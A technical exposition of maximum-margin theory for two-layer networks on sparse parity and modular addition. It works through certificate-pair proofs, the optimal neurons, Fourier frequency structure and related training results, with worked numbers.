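Under the matched norm $L_{2,k+1}$, the sum in brackets is at most 1 for a network of norm 1, so the upper bound for the whole network is $\gamma$ and we only need to find the best single neuron. With more than two possible answers, this step needs a modified margin, called the class-weighted margin, because the highest score among the wrong answers is not a sum over neurons.

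For example, take $k=2$ and three bits, of which the first two are relevant. The label is $x_1x_2$, and

$$(u\cdot x)^2=u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2+2u_1u_2x_1x_2+2u_1u_3x_1x_3+2u_2u_3x_2x_3 .$$

If we multiply this by $x_1x_2$ and average over all eight inputs, every term vanishes except $2u_1u_2$. For general $k$, a term survives only if it contains each relevant bit exactly once. There are $k!$ orders in which to pick these bits from the $k$ factors, so the neuron's average margin is

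$$\sqrt2\;k!\;\beta\prod_{i\in S}u_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of relevant positions.

The squares of the neuron's weights must add up to at most 1. Weight on an irrelevant bit takes up part of this total without increasing the product, so the best neuron has none. The product of the remaining $k+1$ numbers, $\beta$ and the weights on the relevant bits, is largest when their squares all equal $1/(k+1)$. This gives

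$$\gamma=k!\,\sqrt{2\,(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}.$$

The value is about 0.544 for $k=2$, 0.530 for $k=3$ and 0.607 for $k=4$ (own calculation).

Other neurons do worse. For $k=2$, a neuron with unequal weights 2 and 1 on the two relevant bits reaches only 80% of the best average margin. For $k=4$ and ten bits, a neuron that spreads its input weights equally over all ten bits reaches 16% of the best average margin (own calculation).

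### Combining the neurons

The best single neuron does not solve the task. For $k=2$, one such neuron computes a positive multiple of $(x_1+x_2)^2$. Its margin is 1.089 when the two bits agree and 0 when they differ, so its average margin is 0.544 but its smallest is 0. Another optimal neuron computes a negative multiple of $(x_1-x_2)^2$, with margin 0 when the bits agree and 1.089 when they differ. Their sum is a positive multiple of $x_1x_2$, which has the right sign on every input.

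The table shows the weights of both neurons at length 1 (own calculation).

| Neuron | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $w_+$ | $w_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1+x_2)^2$ | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.408 | −0.408 |
| $(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 0.577 | −0.577 | −0.408 | 0.408 |

To give the network norm 1, we multiply all these weights by $2^{-1/3}\approx0.794$, so that the cubes of the two neurons' lengths add up to 1. This halves each neuron's contribution to the scores. On the input (+1, +1), the second neuron contributes nothing. For the first neuron, $u\cdot x$ is 1.155 before scaling, and its square is 1.333. The score for the label +1 is therefore ½ × 1.333 × 0.408 = 0.272, and the score for −1 is −0.272. The margin is 0.544 on this and every other input. This equals the upper bound, so the network forms a certificate pair with the uniform weighting.

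For larger $k$, the construction uses one neuron for every pattern of signs on the relevant bits. Neurons with opposite patterns compute the same function, so $2^{k-1}$ neurons are enough. If two patterns differ only on bit $i$, their neurons have opposite output signs, so any term without bit $i$ cancels between them. The sum over all neurons is therefore a multiple of the product of the relevant bits. For $k=4$ there are eight neurons. When all relevant bits are +1, one neuron contributes $4^4=256$, four contribute $-2^4=-16$ each and three contribute 0. The total is 192, which is $8\times 4!$ (own calculation).

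### Why the norm has to match

Mixing works because, under the matched norm, any lengths with $\sum_i\ell_i^{\,k+1}=1$ give the same average margin, so we can choose them to even out the margins across examples. Morwani and colleagues point out that their calculation also gives the optimal lengths for other norms, but those norms don't allow this choice.

Under the ordinary L2 norm, for example, the average margin tends to be larger when the weight is concentrated in few neurons, and for $k=2$ it is largest when a single neuron has all the weight. This neuron has a margin of 0 on half the inputs, so it does not form a certificate pair with the uniform weighting. A separate argument shows that the maximum-margin network under the L2 norm for $k=2$ consists of the same two neurons at equal length, with a margin of 0.385 (own calculation).

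### Why every maximum-margin network looks like this

A certificate pair also constrains every other maximum-margin solution. If another network of norm 1 has margin $\gamma^*$, its average margin under $q^*$ is at least $\gamma^*$. No network of norm 1 has an average above $\gamma^*$, so the average is exactly $\gamma^*$. This requires every neuron with non-zero weights to be a scaled copy of an optimal neuron, and every example with positive weight under $q^*$ to have a margin of exactly $\gamma^*$.

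This gives the parity theorem of Morwani and colleagues. For a network with activation $x^k$ and at least $2^{k-1}$ neurons, the largest $L_{2,k+1}$ margin over all $2^n$ inputs is $k!\sqrt{2(k+1)^{-(k+1)}}$. In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has zero weight on the irrelevant bits, and its weights on the relevant bits all have absolute value equal to the length of its output weight vector $w$. The two entries of $w$ are opposite, and the product of the signs of the neuron's relevant input weights determines which entry is positive.

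The theorem does not state how many neurons have each sign pattern, but equal margins require all $2^{k-1}$ patterns to be present with equal total strength, where a pattern's strength is the sum of $\ell^{\,k+1}$ over its neurons. A network with fewer than $2^{k-1}$ neurons therefore cannot reach this margin (own calculation). It may still be able to solve the task, since Barak and colleagues give $k$ as the minimum width for representing a parity of $k$ bits.

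### How much the activation assumes

The theorem uses an activation whose degree equals $k$, the number of relevant bits, so whoever builds the network must know $k$ in advance. If the degree is lower than $k$, the average margin of every neuron is 0 and, by the upper bound, no such network can classify all inputs correctly.

If the degree is too high, the optimal neurons can change. Take two relevant bits and the activation $x^4$, with the matched norm $L_{2,5}$. The expansion of $(u\cdot x)^4$ contains terms such as $x_1x_2x_3^2$, which equal $x_1x_2$ because $x_3^2$ is always 1. Irrelevant weights can therefore help to produce the label. The average margin is proportional to

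$$4u_1u_2\,\big(u_1^2+u_2^2+3r^2\big),$$

where $r^2$ is the sum of the squared weights on the irrelevant bits. It is largest when $r^2$ is a quarter of the squared input weights, and the maximum is 12.5% higher than without irrelevant weights. Combining all sign patterns again gives equal margins on all inputs. Every maximum-margin network in this setting thus has a quarter of its squared input weight on irrelevant bits, although it answers every input correctly (own calculation). Having a large margin therefore does not by itself remove the irrelevant weights.

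### The largest margin for ReLU networks

The ReLU activation does not depend on $k$, and the matched norm for a two-layer ReLU network is the ordinary L2 norm, so the proof method can be applied to the setting closest to everyday training. Most ReLU studies use a single output whose sign is the predicted label, so the margin is the label times the output.

For $k=2$ the method gives a complete answer. ReLU$(z)$ equals half of $z+|z|$, and the $z$ part averages to 0 against the label $x_1x_2$. The neurons with the largest average margin have two weights of equal size on the relevant bits and zero elsewhere. Four of them suffice, because

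$$|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|=2x_1x_2$$

and each absolute value is a sum of two ReLU neurons. The largest normalised L2 margin is $1/(4\sqrt2)\approx0.177$, whatever the number of irrelevant bits (own calculation).

Wei and colleagues had used essentially this network in 2018. In their dataset, the two informative coordinates are (±1, 0) for one label and (0, ±1) for the other, which is two-bit parity rotated by 45 degrees, and the remaining coordinates are random signs. Their four-neuron network computes $|x_1|-|x_2|$. Because its normalised margin does not shrink as irrelevant coordinates are added, the minimiser of the loss with a small L2 penalty has a test error of order at most $\sqrt{n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $N$ is the number of training examples.

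The neural tangent kernel, by contrast, describes very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model on fixed features set by its random starting weights. With fewer than about $n^2$ examples, the kernel method keeps a constant error rate on this dataset. The largest margin thus helps a network learn from few examples, provided that training can find it.

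### Does training reach the largest margin on two bits?

Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, compared what different methods provably need to learn two-bit parity with test error $\varepsilon$. The table shows some of these requirements, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The guarantee for two-phase training comes from Barak and colleagues, the one for noisy training from Wei and colleagues, and the other two from Telgarsky.

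| Method | Width | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | $n^2$ | $n^2/\varepsilon$ | $n^2/\varepsilon$ |
| SGD on the first layer, then on the second | constant | $n^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Gradient flow with added noise | infinite | $n/\varepsilon$ | unbounded |
| Gradient flow that cannot rotate the input weights | $n^n$ | $n/\varepsilon$ | unbounded |

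The methods that need only about $n/\varepsilon$ examples rely on the global maximum margin, and they are all impractical. In Telgarsky's version, each neuron's input weights can change in length but not in direction. Every useful direction must therefore have a neuron close to it from the start, which requires a width of about $n^n$, or roughly $10^{26}$ for $n=20$.

For ordinary gradient flow, Telgarsky proves a weaker guarantee, that the normalised margin reaches at least 1/4096 of the margin available to the kernel. This is enough to escape some of the bad KKT points, since earlier theory allowed the margin to stay arbitrarily small. He also trained networks of 16 and 256 neurons on 64 examples of 20 bits each. The neurons that grew most also turned most, and those in the wider network turned less and differed more in size.

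A year later, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) closed most of the gap in the number of examples by proving that standard SGD on both layers of a ReLU network learns two-bit parity from about $n$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. While the weights are small, many neurons develop almost independently, and some learn features that depend on the relevant bits. SGD then keeps these features in balance while they grow. Only a small fraction of the neurons needs to learn them, because the output weights of those neurons grow at the same time and amplify the features. The theorem guarantees a small test error, but it does not show that the network reaches the maximum-margin solution described above.

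The result applies to data where only the product of the two bits predicts the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies the same kind of network and training and proves that SGD favours a shortcut feature over the two-bit rule.

### How training finds the relevant bits

For more than two bits, the main difficulty is finding the set $S$. In 2022 Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, using fresh random examples at every step. The networks included ReLU networks, networks with activation $x^k$ and a transformer. For every combination of architecture, loss function, starting distribution and batch size, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy in at least 5 of 25 runs, except that the transformer and the networks with only $k$ neurons needed batches of at least 16 examples.

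The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to a known lower bound for gradient-type methods on noisy labels. For most networks, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and activation $x^k$ had no such plateau, so the activation in the theorem also makes the task easier to learn.

The plateau looks like blind search, but runs never succeeded unusually early, as random guessing sometimes would. Barak and colleagues show that the gradient contains information about $S$ from the start. Consider a single ReLU neuron with all input weights equal to 1, trained to make its output agree with the label $y$. The gradient for weight $i$ is

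$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf 1[\textstyle\sum_j x_j\ge 0]\,\big].$$

The product $y\,x_i$ is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant bits if bit $i$ is relevant, and of $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the majority of the bits is positive depends more strongly on a product of fewer bits.

With five bits, two of them relevant, the gradient is −0.1875 for a relevant weight and +0.0625 for an irrelevant one, so a gradient step raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three (own calculation). The difference between these two gradients is the Fourier gap. It shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so about $n^{k-1}$ examples are needed to detect it above the sampling noise.

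Barak and colleagues use this to prove that training converges for ReLU networks, but only for even $k$, starting weights of ±1 and batches of about $n^k$ examples. In their experiments, training also worked with a single example per step.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on this mechanism to calculate how precise the gradients must be. It replaces neurons that take all the bits as input with tanh neurons that each take only a pool of $s$ bits. The useful part of the gradient is then of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$, so smaller pools work with less precise gradients. At the other extreme, a network with a fixed neuron for every set of $k-1$ bits needs only constant precision but about $n^{k-1}$ neurons.

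The size of the largest margin does not reflect this difficulty. In the theorem for $x^k$ networks, it does not depend on $n$, and it is larger for $k=4$ than for $k=2$. For ReLU networks with biases, *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that $k+1$ neurons can compute any parity of $k$ bits exactly, with a total L2 norm of at most $6k^{3/2}$. The largest normalised margin is therefore at least $1/(36k^3)$ (own calculation), while the training time grows exponentially with $k$.

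### Which ReLU neurons remain after training

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined the neurons of trained ReLU networks directly. The networks had 1,000 neurons with biases and took 40 input bits, three of which were relevant. They were trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay and the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin on an example reaches 1. The networks first fitted the training examples while test accuracy stayed at chance, then much later jumped to 100% test accuracy.

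To find the neurons that matter, they removed those with the smallest input weights as long as the predictions stayed the same. The number of remaining neurons fell by orders of magnitude as test accuracy rose. Over five runs, it ended at 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Until shortly before the jump in accuracy, these neurons had about the same average norm as the others. They then grew quickly while the rest slowly decayed. The pattern was similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant bits.

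Sparse parity has since become a common test problem. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the same parity problem with 1,000 ReLU neurons to study delayed generalisation, and *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) uses parities of two to four bits out of as many as 400 to test a method for speeding up generalisation.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that the surviving neurons compute parity case by case. They base this on the number of neurons, not on a comparison of the weights. Eight neurons can compute the parity of three bits if each responds to one of the eight possible patterns, and the researchers also construct a network that uses six. They note that four neurons are enough in principle, but their networks did not find such a solution.

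The margin helps explain these numbers. A ReLU network without biases cannot solve three-bit parity. Because ReLU$(z)-$ReLU$(-z)=z$, its outputs on $x$ and $-x$ differ by a weighted sum of the bits. To solve the task, this sum would need to have the same sign as the parity on every input, which is impossible. A bias in a hidden neuron acts like a weight on an input that is always 1, so a network with these biases is still homogeneous of degree 2.

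If we count the biases in the norm and train on all inputs, the largest normalised L2 margin for $k=3$ is 1/16. The optimal neurons have weights of equal size on the three relevant bits, a bias of the same size and zero elsewhere. One of them is ReLU$(x_1+x_2+x_3-1)$, which responds to a single pattern, and eight neurons of this kind form a maximum-margin network. There are also maximum-margin networks with six neurons and with four. With $X=x_1+x_2+x_3$, one with four is

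$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(X-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(X+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-X)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-X-1).$$

Its output is 2, −2, 2 and −2 for $X=3$, 1, −1 and −3, so its sign always matches the parity. Merrill and colleagues describe a different four-neuron network with a slightly smaller margin, 1/18. Their six-neuron network, with the weights they give, has about a seventeenth of the largest margin (own calculation).

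Their proposed list of cases is thus a maximum-margin solution when the training data contains all inputs. However, their networks were trained on only 1,000 of about $10^{12}$ possible inputs, and a network that also uses irrelevant bits may have the largest margin on such a sample. Even on the full data, the matched norm allows many mixtures of optimal neurons, so the margin cannot explain why training ended with six or eight neurons and never four.

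## Modular addition: one frequency per neuron, every frequency in the network

A parity example has only one wrong answer, so its margin is the difference between two scores, and the neurons' contributions to that difference add up. Modular addition has $p-1$ wrong answers, and the margin depends on the one with the highest score, so the argument that reduced the search to a single neuron no longer works.

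Suppose there are three possible answers and the first is correct. One neuron gives them the scores 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0 and 1. Each neuron alone has a margin of 0, but their scores add up to 2, 1 and 1, a margin of 1 (own calculation). So the neurons that give the network the largest margin need not have the largest margins individually.

### Averaging over the wrong answers

Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong score with an average. Their class-weighted margin is

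$$g'(\theta,x,y)=f_y-\sum_{c\ne y}\tau_c\,f_c ,$$

where the weights $\tau_c$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and may differ from example to example. With equal weights, each neuron in the example above has a class-weighted margin of ½, and the pair has 1. The class-weighted margins add up because the formula contains no maximum.

An average is never larger than the maximum, so $g'$ is at least as large as the true margin $g$. This extends the upper bound from the parity proof by one step. For every weighting $q$ of the examples,

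$$\gamma^*\ \le\ \max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le1}\mathbb E_q[g]\ \le\ \max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le1}\mathbb E_q[g'].$$

Under a matched norm, the last quantity is again the value of the best single neuron of length 1. The bound is exact only if the network and the weighting of the examples form a certificate pair, as before, and the weights $\tau$ are nonzero only for wrong answers with the highest wrong score. In the example with three answers, the two neurons together meet the condition on $\tau$ because both wrong answers score 1.

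For addition, Morwani and colleagues weight all $p^2$ pairs equally and give each wrong answer weight $1/(p-1)$. The symmetry of the addition table makes this a natural guess. Multiplying $a$, $b$ and the answer by the same non-zero number mod $p$ keeps a correct sum correct. When $p$ is prime, such a multiplication can turn any wrong answer's difference from the correct one into any other non-zero difference, so no wrong answer has a special role (own calculation).

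### The theorem

The theorem concerns the quadratic network on the full table for a prime $p>2$, with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and no biases. Its largest normalised $L_{2,3}$ margin is

$$\gamma^*=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)} .$$

In every network that reaches this margin, each active neuron has the form

$$u_a=\lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_u+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta a}{p}\big),\quad v_b=\lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_v+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta b}{p}\big),\quad w_c=\lambda\cos\!\big(\theta_w+\tfrac{2\pi\zeta c}{p}\big),$$

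with $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$. The three lists have the same amplitude $\lambda$ and the same frequency $\zeta$, which is a whole number from 1 to $(p-1)/2$. Every one of these frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

For $p=71$ the formula gives a margin of about $4.61\times10^{-4}$ and a width of 280 neurons. For $p=23$ it gives $2.58\times10^{-3}$ and 88 neurons (own calculation).

### From weights to frequencies

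The first step of the proof is to work out the average class-weighted margin of one neuron. Consider the answer that lies $\delta$ below the correct one, $c=a+b-\delta$, and let

$$\eta(\delta)=\mathbb E_{a,b}\big[(u_a+v_b)^2\,w_{a+b-\delta}\big]$$

be the average score that the neuron gives it, with all positions counted mod $p$. The average class-weighted margin is $\eta(0)$ minus the average of $\eta(\delta)$ over all $\delta\neq0$.

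Adding a constant to all entries of $w$ changes every score equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so we can assume that the entries of $w$ add up to zero. The term $u_a^2\,w_{a+b-\delta}$ then averages to zero, because for a fixed $a$ the position $a+b-\delta$ runs through all $p$ answers as $b$ runs through all $p$ numbers. The term with $v_b^2$ averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves only $2u_av_b\,w_{a+b-\delta}$.

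Now write each of the three lists as a sum of waves. In an average over all pairs, a product of three waves cancels unless their frequencies match. What remains is

$$\frac{2}{(p-1)\,p^2}\sum_{j\neq0}\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$

The transform of a list of real numbers has the same size at $j$ and at $-j$, with opposite phases. The terms for $j$ and $-j$ therefore combine into one cosine. Let $A_j$ be the product of the three sizes $|\hat u(j)|$, $|\hat v(j)|$ and $|\hat w(j)|$, let $\theta_u(j)$ be the phase of $\hat u(j)$, and likewise for $v$ and $w$. With $\varphi_j=\theta_u(j)+\theta_v(j)-\theta_w(j)$, the average class-weighted margin becomes

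$$\frac{4}{p^2\,(p-1)}\sum_{1\le j\le (p-1)/2}A_j\cos\varphi_j .$$

Shifting a wave along the circle does not change the norm of the weights, so the best neuron has phases satisfying $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ at each frequency it uses, which makes the cosine equal to 1. For example, if the wave in $u$ moves by one position and the wave in $v$ by two, the wave in $w$ has to move by three.

### Why each neuron has one frequency

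A neuron's length limits the sizes of its waves. By Plancherel's theorem, the squared entries of a list sum to $1/p$ times the sum of the squared sizes in its Fourier transform. For a neuron of length 1, the squared sizes in $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ therefore sum to $p$. Let $z(j)=|\hat u(j)|^2+|\hat v(j)|^2+|\hat w(j)|^2$ be the neuron's power at frequency $j$. Each nonzero frequency occurs twice, at $j$ and at $-j$, so the values of $z$ over the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies sum to at most $p/2$.

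For a given $z(j)$, the product of the three sizes is largest when they are equal, and it is then $(z(j)/3)^{3/2}$. It remains to divide the power $p/2$ among the frequencies so that the sum of the $z(j)^{3/2}$ is as large as possible. Because the exponent is greater than 1, halving the power at a frequency leaves only 35% of its contribution. A neuron that divides its power equally between two frequencies reaches 71% of the best average, and one that divides it equally among 35 frequencies reaches 17% (own calculation). The best neuron puts everything on one frequency, which gives

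$$\frac{4}{(p-1)\,p^2}\Big(\frac p6\Big)^{3/2}=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)} .$$

The same formula shows why the memorising network has a smaller margin. Each of its neurons has three one-hot lists, with the 1s at $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. Since the third position is the sum of the first two, the neuron satisfies the phase condition at every frequency. But its power is spread evenly over all frequencies and the constant part, which accounts for the sixfold gap at $p=71$ (own calculation).

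A single optimal neuron does not solve the task. For $p=5$, frequency 1, all phases equal to 0 and a weight vector of length 1, the amplitude is $\sqrt{2/(3p)}=0.365$. On the pair (3, 4), the sum $u_3+v_4$ is −0.183 and its square is 0.033. The neuron gives the correct answer 2 a score of −0.010 and the wrong answer 0 a score of 0.012 (own calculation). The proof requires a combination of optimal neurons that treats all pairs and all wrong answers alike.

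### Eight neurons that compute a cosine

Let $x=2\pi\zeta a/p$, $y=2\pi\zeta b/p$ and $z=2\pi\zeta c/p$. The cosine that identifies the correct answer expands into four products:

$$\cos(x+y-z)=\cos x\cos y\cos z-\sin x\sin y\cos z+\sin x\cos y\sin z+\cos x\sin y\sin z .$$

Two quadratic neurons can compute each product, since $(s+t)^2-(s-t)^2=4st$. The table shows the pairs that Morwani and colleagues use.

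| Product | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| $\cos x\cos y\cos z$ | $(\cos x+\cos y)^2\cos z$ | $-(\cos x-\cos y)^2\cos z$ |
| $-\sin x\sin y\cos z$ | $(\sin x-\sin y)^2\cos z$ | $-(\sin x+\sin y)^2\cos z$ |
| $\sin x\cos y\sin z$ | $(\sin x+\cos y)^2\sin z$ | $-(\sin x-\cos y)^2\sin z$ |
| $\cos x\sin y\sin z$ | $(\cos x+\sin y)^2\sin z$ | $-(\cos x-\sin y)^2\sin z$ |

Each pair adds up to four times its product. A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn, and a minus sign shifts a cosine by half a turn, so all eight neurons have the required form. Their phases satisfy $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$ up to full turns. Together, the eight neurons compute $4\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$. The network has eight neurons for each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, or $4(p-1)$ in total.

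This network is a special case of the cosine networks Gromov constructed in 2023. The new result is that this network has the largest possible margin and that every network with this margin consists of such neurons.

Eight neurons per frequency are sufficient but not necessary. Six neurons with $\theta_u=k/3$, $\theta_v=-k/6$ and $\theta_w=k/6$ of a full turn, for $k=0,1,\dots,5$, add up to three times the same cosine. The theorem's conclusions therefore hold at a width of $3(p-1)$, or 210 neurons for $p=71$ (own calculation).

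If all neurons have equal length, the network's score for $c$ is proportional to the sum of the cosines over all frequencies:

$$\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)}{p}=\begin{cases}\frac{p-1}{2}&\text{if } c=a+b \bmod p,\\[2pt]-\frac12&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Morwani and colleagues print 0 instead of −½ for the wrong answers, but the margin in their theorem follows only with −½ (own calculation). With either value, all wrong answers have the same score and all pairs have the same margin, so the conditions for an exact bound hold. For $p=5$ and norm 1, the correct answer scores 0.0243 and each wrong answer scores −0.0061. The difference, 0.0304, is $\gamma^*$ (own calculation).

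### Why a single frequency has a tiny margin

One frequency is enough to answer every pair correctly, but with a small margin. For $p=71$ and frequency 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.9961, so the margin is $1-\cos(2\pi/71)\approx0.0039$.

Dividing the same total weight equally among all 35 frequencies gives each cosine a weight of 1/35. The correct answer still scores 1, but every wrong answer scores −1/70. The margin is 71/70, about 259 times the single-frequency margin (own calculation).

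Both networks have a class-weighted margin of 71/70. A cosine sums to zero over all 71 answers, so the wrong scores of the single-frequency network also average −1/70. That network fails the extra condition on the wrong answers because the weights $\tau$ cover all 70 of them, but only two have the highest wrong score. All frequencies are equally good for a single neuron, and combining them is worthwhile only because it lowers the highest wrong score.

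The table compares the normalised $L_{2,3}$ margins of three networks that all answer every pair correctly, in units of $10^{-4}$ (own calculation).

| $p$ | All frequencies | Neurons in the theorem | One frequency | Memorising network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 304 | 16 | 168 | 154 |
| 23 | 25.8 | 88 | 0.915 | 7.28 |
| 71 | 4.61 | 280 | 0.0178 | 0.764 |

For $p=71$, the memorising network's margin is about 43 times the single-frequency network's. As $p$ grows, the largest margin shrinks like $p^{-3/2}$, the memorising network's like $p^{-2}$ and the single-frequency network's like $p^{-7/2}$. The advantage of cosines thus comes from having many frequencies, not from the cosine shape alone. The theorem does not cover networks with too few neurons for a full set of frequencies.

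### Why every frequency must appear

The construction shows that one maximum-margin network uses all frequencies. To show that they all do, Morwani and colleagues start from the fact that, as for parity, every example in a maximum-margin network has a margin of exactly $\gamma^*$. Since the weights $\tau$ treat all wrong answers alike, the wrong answers to a given pair must also have equal scores. The scores therefore have the form

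$$f_c(a,b)=F(a,b)+\gamma^*\cdot\mathbf 1[c=a+b],$$

where $F(a,b)$ is the common score of the wrong answers and the last factor is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

That last factor contains every frequency in equal measure:

$$\mathbf 1[c=a+b]=\frac1p\Big(1+2\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\frac{2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)}{p}\Big).$$

Every frequency appears in the network because the wrong answers can all have equal scores only if the scores contain the wave $\cos(2\pi\zeta(a+b-c)/p)$ for every frequency $\zeta$. Only neurons of frequency $\zeta$ can produce this wave. A neuron's terms $u_a^2w_c$ and $v_b^2w_c$ cannot produce it, because each depends on only one of the inputs $a$ and $b$, and the remaining term $2u_av_bw_c$ contains only waves of the neuron's own frequency. The function $F(a,b)$ cannot produce it either, because it does not depend on $c$.

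Although the theorem does not state it, the same comparison shows that the cubed lengths of the neurons in a maximum-margin network must have the same sum at every frequency, because all the waves have the same coefficient. This sum is $2/(p-1)$, or 1/35 for $p=71$. The number of neurons can differ between frequencies, but one is never enough, because each neuron produces further waves, such as one in $a+b+c$, that other neurons of the same frequency have to cancel (own calculation).

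### What the proof assumes

The proof averages over all input pairs, so it relies on the full table. If some pairs are missing, products of waves with different frequencies no longer cancel exactly, and the symmetry that justified equal weights is lost. The quadratic activation matters because it leaves a single term in which both inputs interact. Under the matched norm $L_{2,3}$, the network can divide its strength among the frequencies, as it could among the sign patterns for parity.

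The other two assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Suppose we add a bias $t$ inside the square of each neuron and count it in the norm. This adds the terms $t^2w_c$, $2tu_aw_c$ and $2tv_bw_c$, which all average to zero for the same reason as $u_a^2w_c$. The bias uses up norm without raising the average class-weighted margin, so it is 0 in every maximum-margin network, and the theorem still holds. This argument doesn't cover constants added directly to the scores, because the network is then no longer homogeneous (own calculation).

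The modulus $p$ also does not have to be prime, because every step works for any odd number above 1. The argument fails for even $p$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, frequency 6 is the alternating list 1, −1, 1, −1, .... This frequency is its own mirror image, so a neuron that uses it does not have to split its power between $j$ and $-j$, and its average class-weighted margin is $\sqrt2$ times that of a neuron with any other frequency. With equal weights on the wrong answers, only frequency-6 neurons would be optimal, but they can only distinguish even sums from odd ones. A certificate for the 12-hour clock would have to weight the wrong answers unequally (own calculation).

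### Sums of more than two numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of $k$ numbers, $(a_1+\dots+a_k)\bmod p$. Li and colleagues published the result at the AISTATS conference in 2025. Their neurons have one list of weights per input and raise the sum to the power $k$:

$$\big(u_1(a_1)+\dots+u_k(a_k)\big)^k\,w .$$

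The network has degree $k+1$, so the matched norm is $L_{2,k+1}$. For a prime $p>2$, the full table and at least $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ neurons, the largest margin is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{2\,k!}{p-1}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^{\,k-1}\,(2k+2)^{k+1}}} .$$

Setting $k=2$ gives the formula for two inputs. As before, each neuron in a maximum-margin network has a single frequency, the phases of its $k$ input lists add up to the phase of its output list, and every frequency appears in the network.

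The proof follows the same steps. When $w$ sums to zero, any term that leaves out one of the inputs averages to zero, and only the product of all $k$ input weights remains, with coefficient $k!$. The contribution of a frequency now grows like its power raised to $(k+1)/2$, so spreading power across frequencies lowers the average even more. For $k=4$, a neuron that splits its power equally between two frequencies reaches only 35% of the best average, compared with 71% for $k=2$ (own calculation).

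The required width comes from the same kind of construction. The cosine of $a_1+\dots+a_k-c$ expands into $2^k$ products of sines and cosines. Computing each product takes $2^{k-1}$ neurons with different sign patterns, as in the parity construction, so each of the $(p-1)/2$ frequencies needs $2^{2k-1}$ neurons under this construction. Li and colleagues note that this width may not be the smallest possible, and for $k=2$ the six-neuron construction does use fewer than the eight neurons this formula gives.

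In their main experiment from 2024, they trained a network of this kind on sums of four numbers mod 47. They used 2,944 neurons, the width in the theorem, which gives 128 for each of the 23 frequencies. After training, nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights lay in one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies. Networks for three and five inputs gave similar results.

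However, the experiment did not meet the theorem's conditions, because Li and colleagues trained on only half of the 4,879,681 entries in the full table for four inputs. The weights still had the predicted form, which suggests that the features do not depend on training on every entry. For $k=4$ and $p=47$, the formula gives a largest margin of about $1.0\times10^{-5}$ (own calculation), but the form of the weights alone does not show how close the network came to it.

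Li and colleagues also trained transformers, which the theorem does not cover. A one-layer transformer with 160 attention heads, trained on half the table for sums of four numbers mod 31, learned attention matrices that were two-dimensional cosine patterns. In two-layer transformers, grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five.

They suggest that the task needs more neurons as $k$ grows, but concede that their theorem does not fully explain the result. The experiment changed $p$ along with $k$, from 97 for two inputs to 5 for five inputs, to keep the tables similar in size. The tables still ranged from about 3,100 to 29,800 entries (own calculation), so the effect of $k$ alone remains unclear.

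### Building the waves into the activation

A quadratic network has to store its cosines in the weights, but much smaller networks can do the task if the activation is itself a sine. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, study networks that add $m$ numbers and use the same input weights for every position, so the order of the numbers does not matter. They prove that two sine neurons without biases solve the task exactly for any fixed $m$.

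One way to build such a network is to give the number $s$ the input weight $2\pi s/p$ in the first neuron, which then outputs $\sin(2\pi S/p)$, where $S$ is the sum of the inputs. The second neuron adds $\pi/(2m)$ to every input weight. Over $m$ inputs this adds up to a quarter turn, so the neuron outputs $\cos(2\pi S/p)$. With output weights $\sin(2\pi c/p)$ and $\cos(2\pi c/p)$, the score for the answer $c$ is $\cos(2\pi(S-c)/p)$ (own calculation). These input weights give a quarter turn for only one value of $m$, but a bias in the second neuron can give it for every $m$. Huang and Li prove that, with biases, the same network of two sine neurons can be exact for all lengths.

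ReLU networks without biases do worse in this setting. Huang and Li show that these networks need at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons, and that no such network can be correct for two lengths that leave different remainders when divided by $p$.

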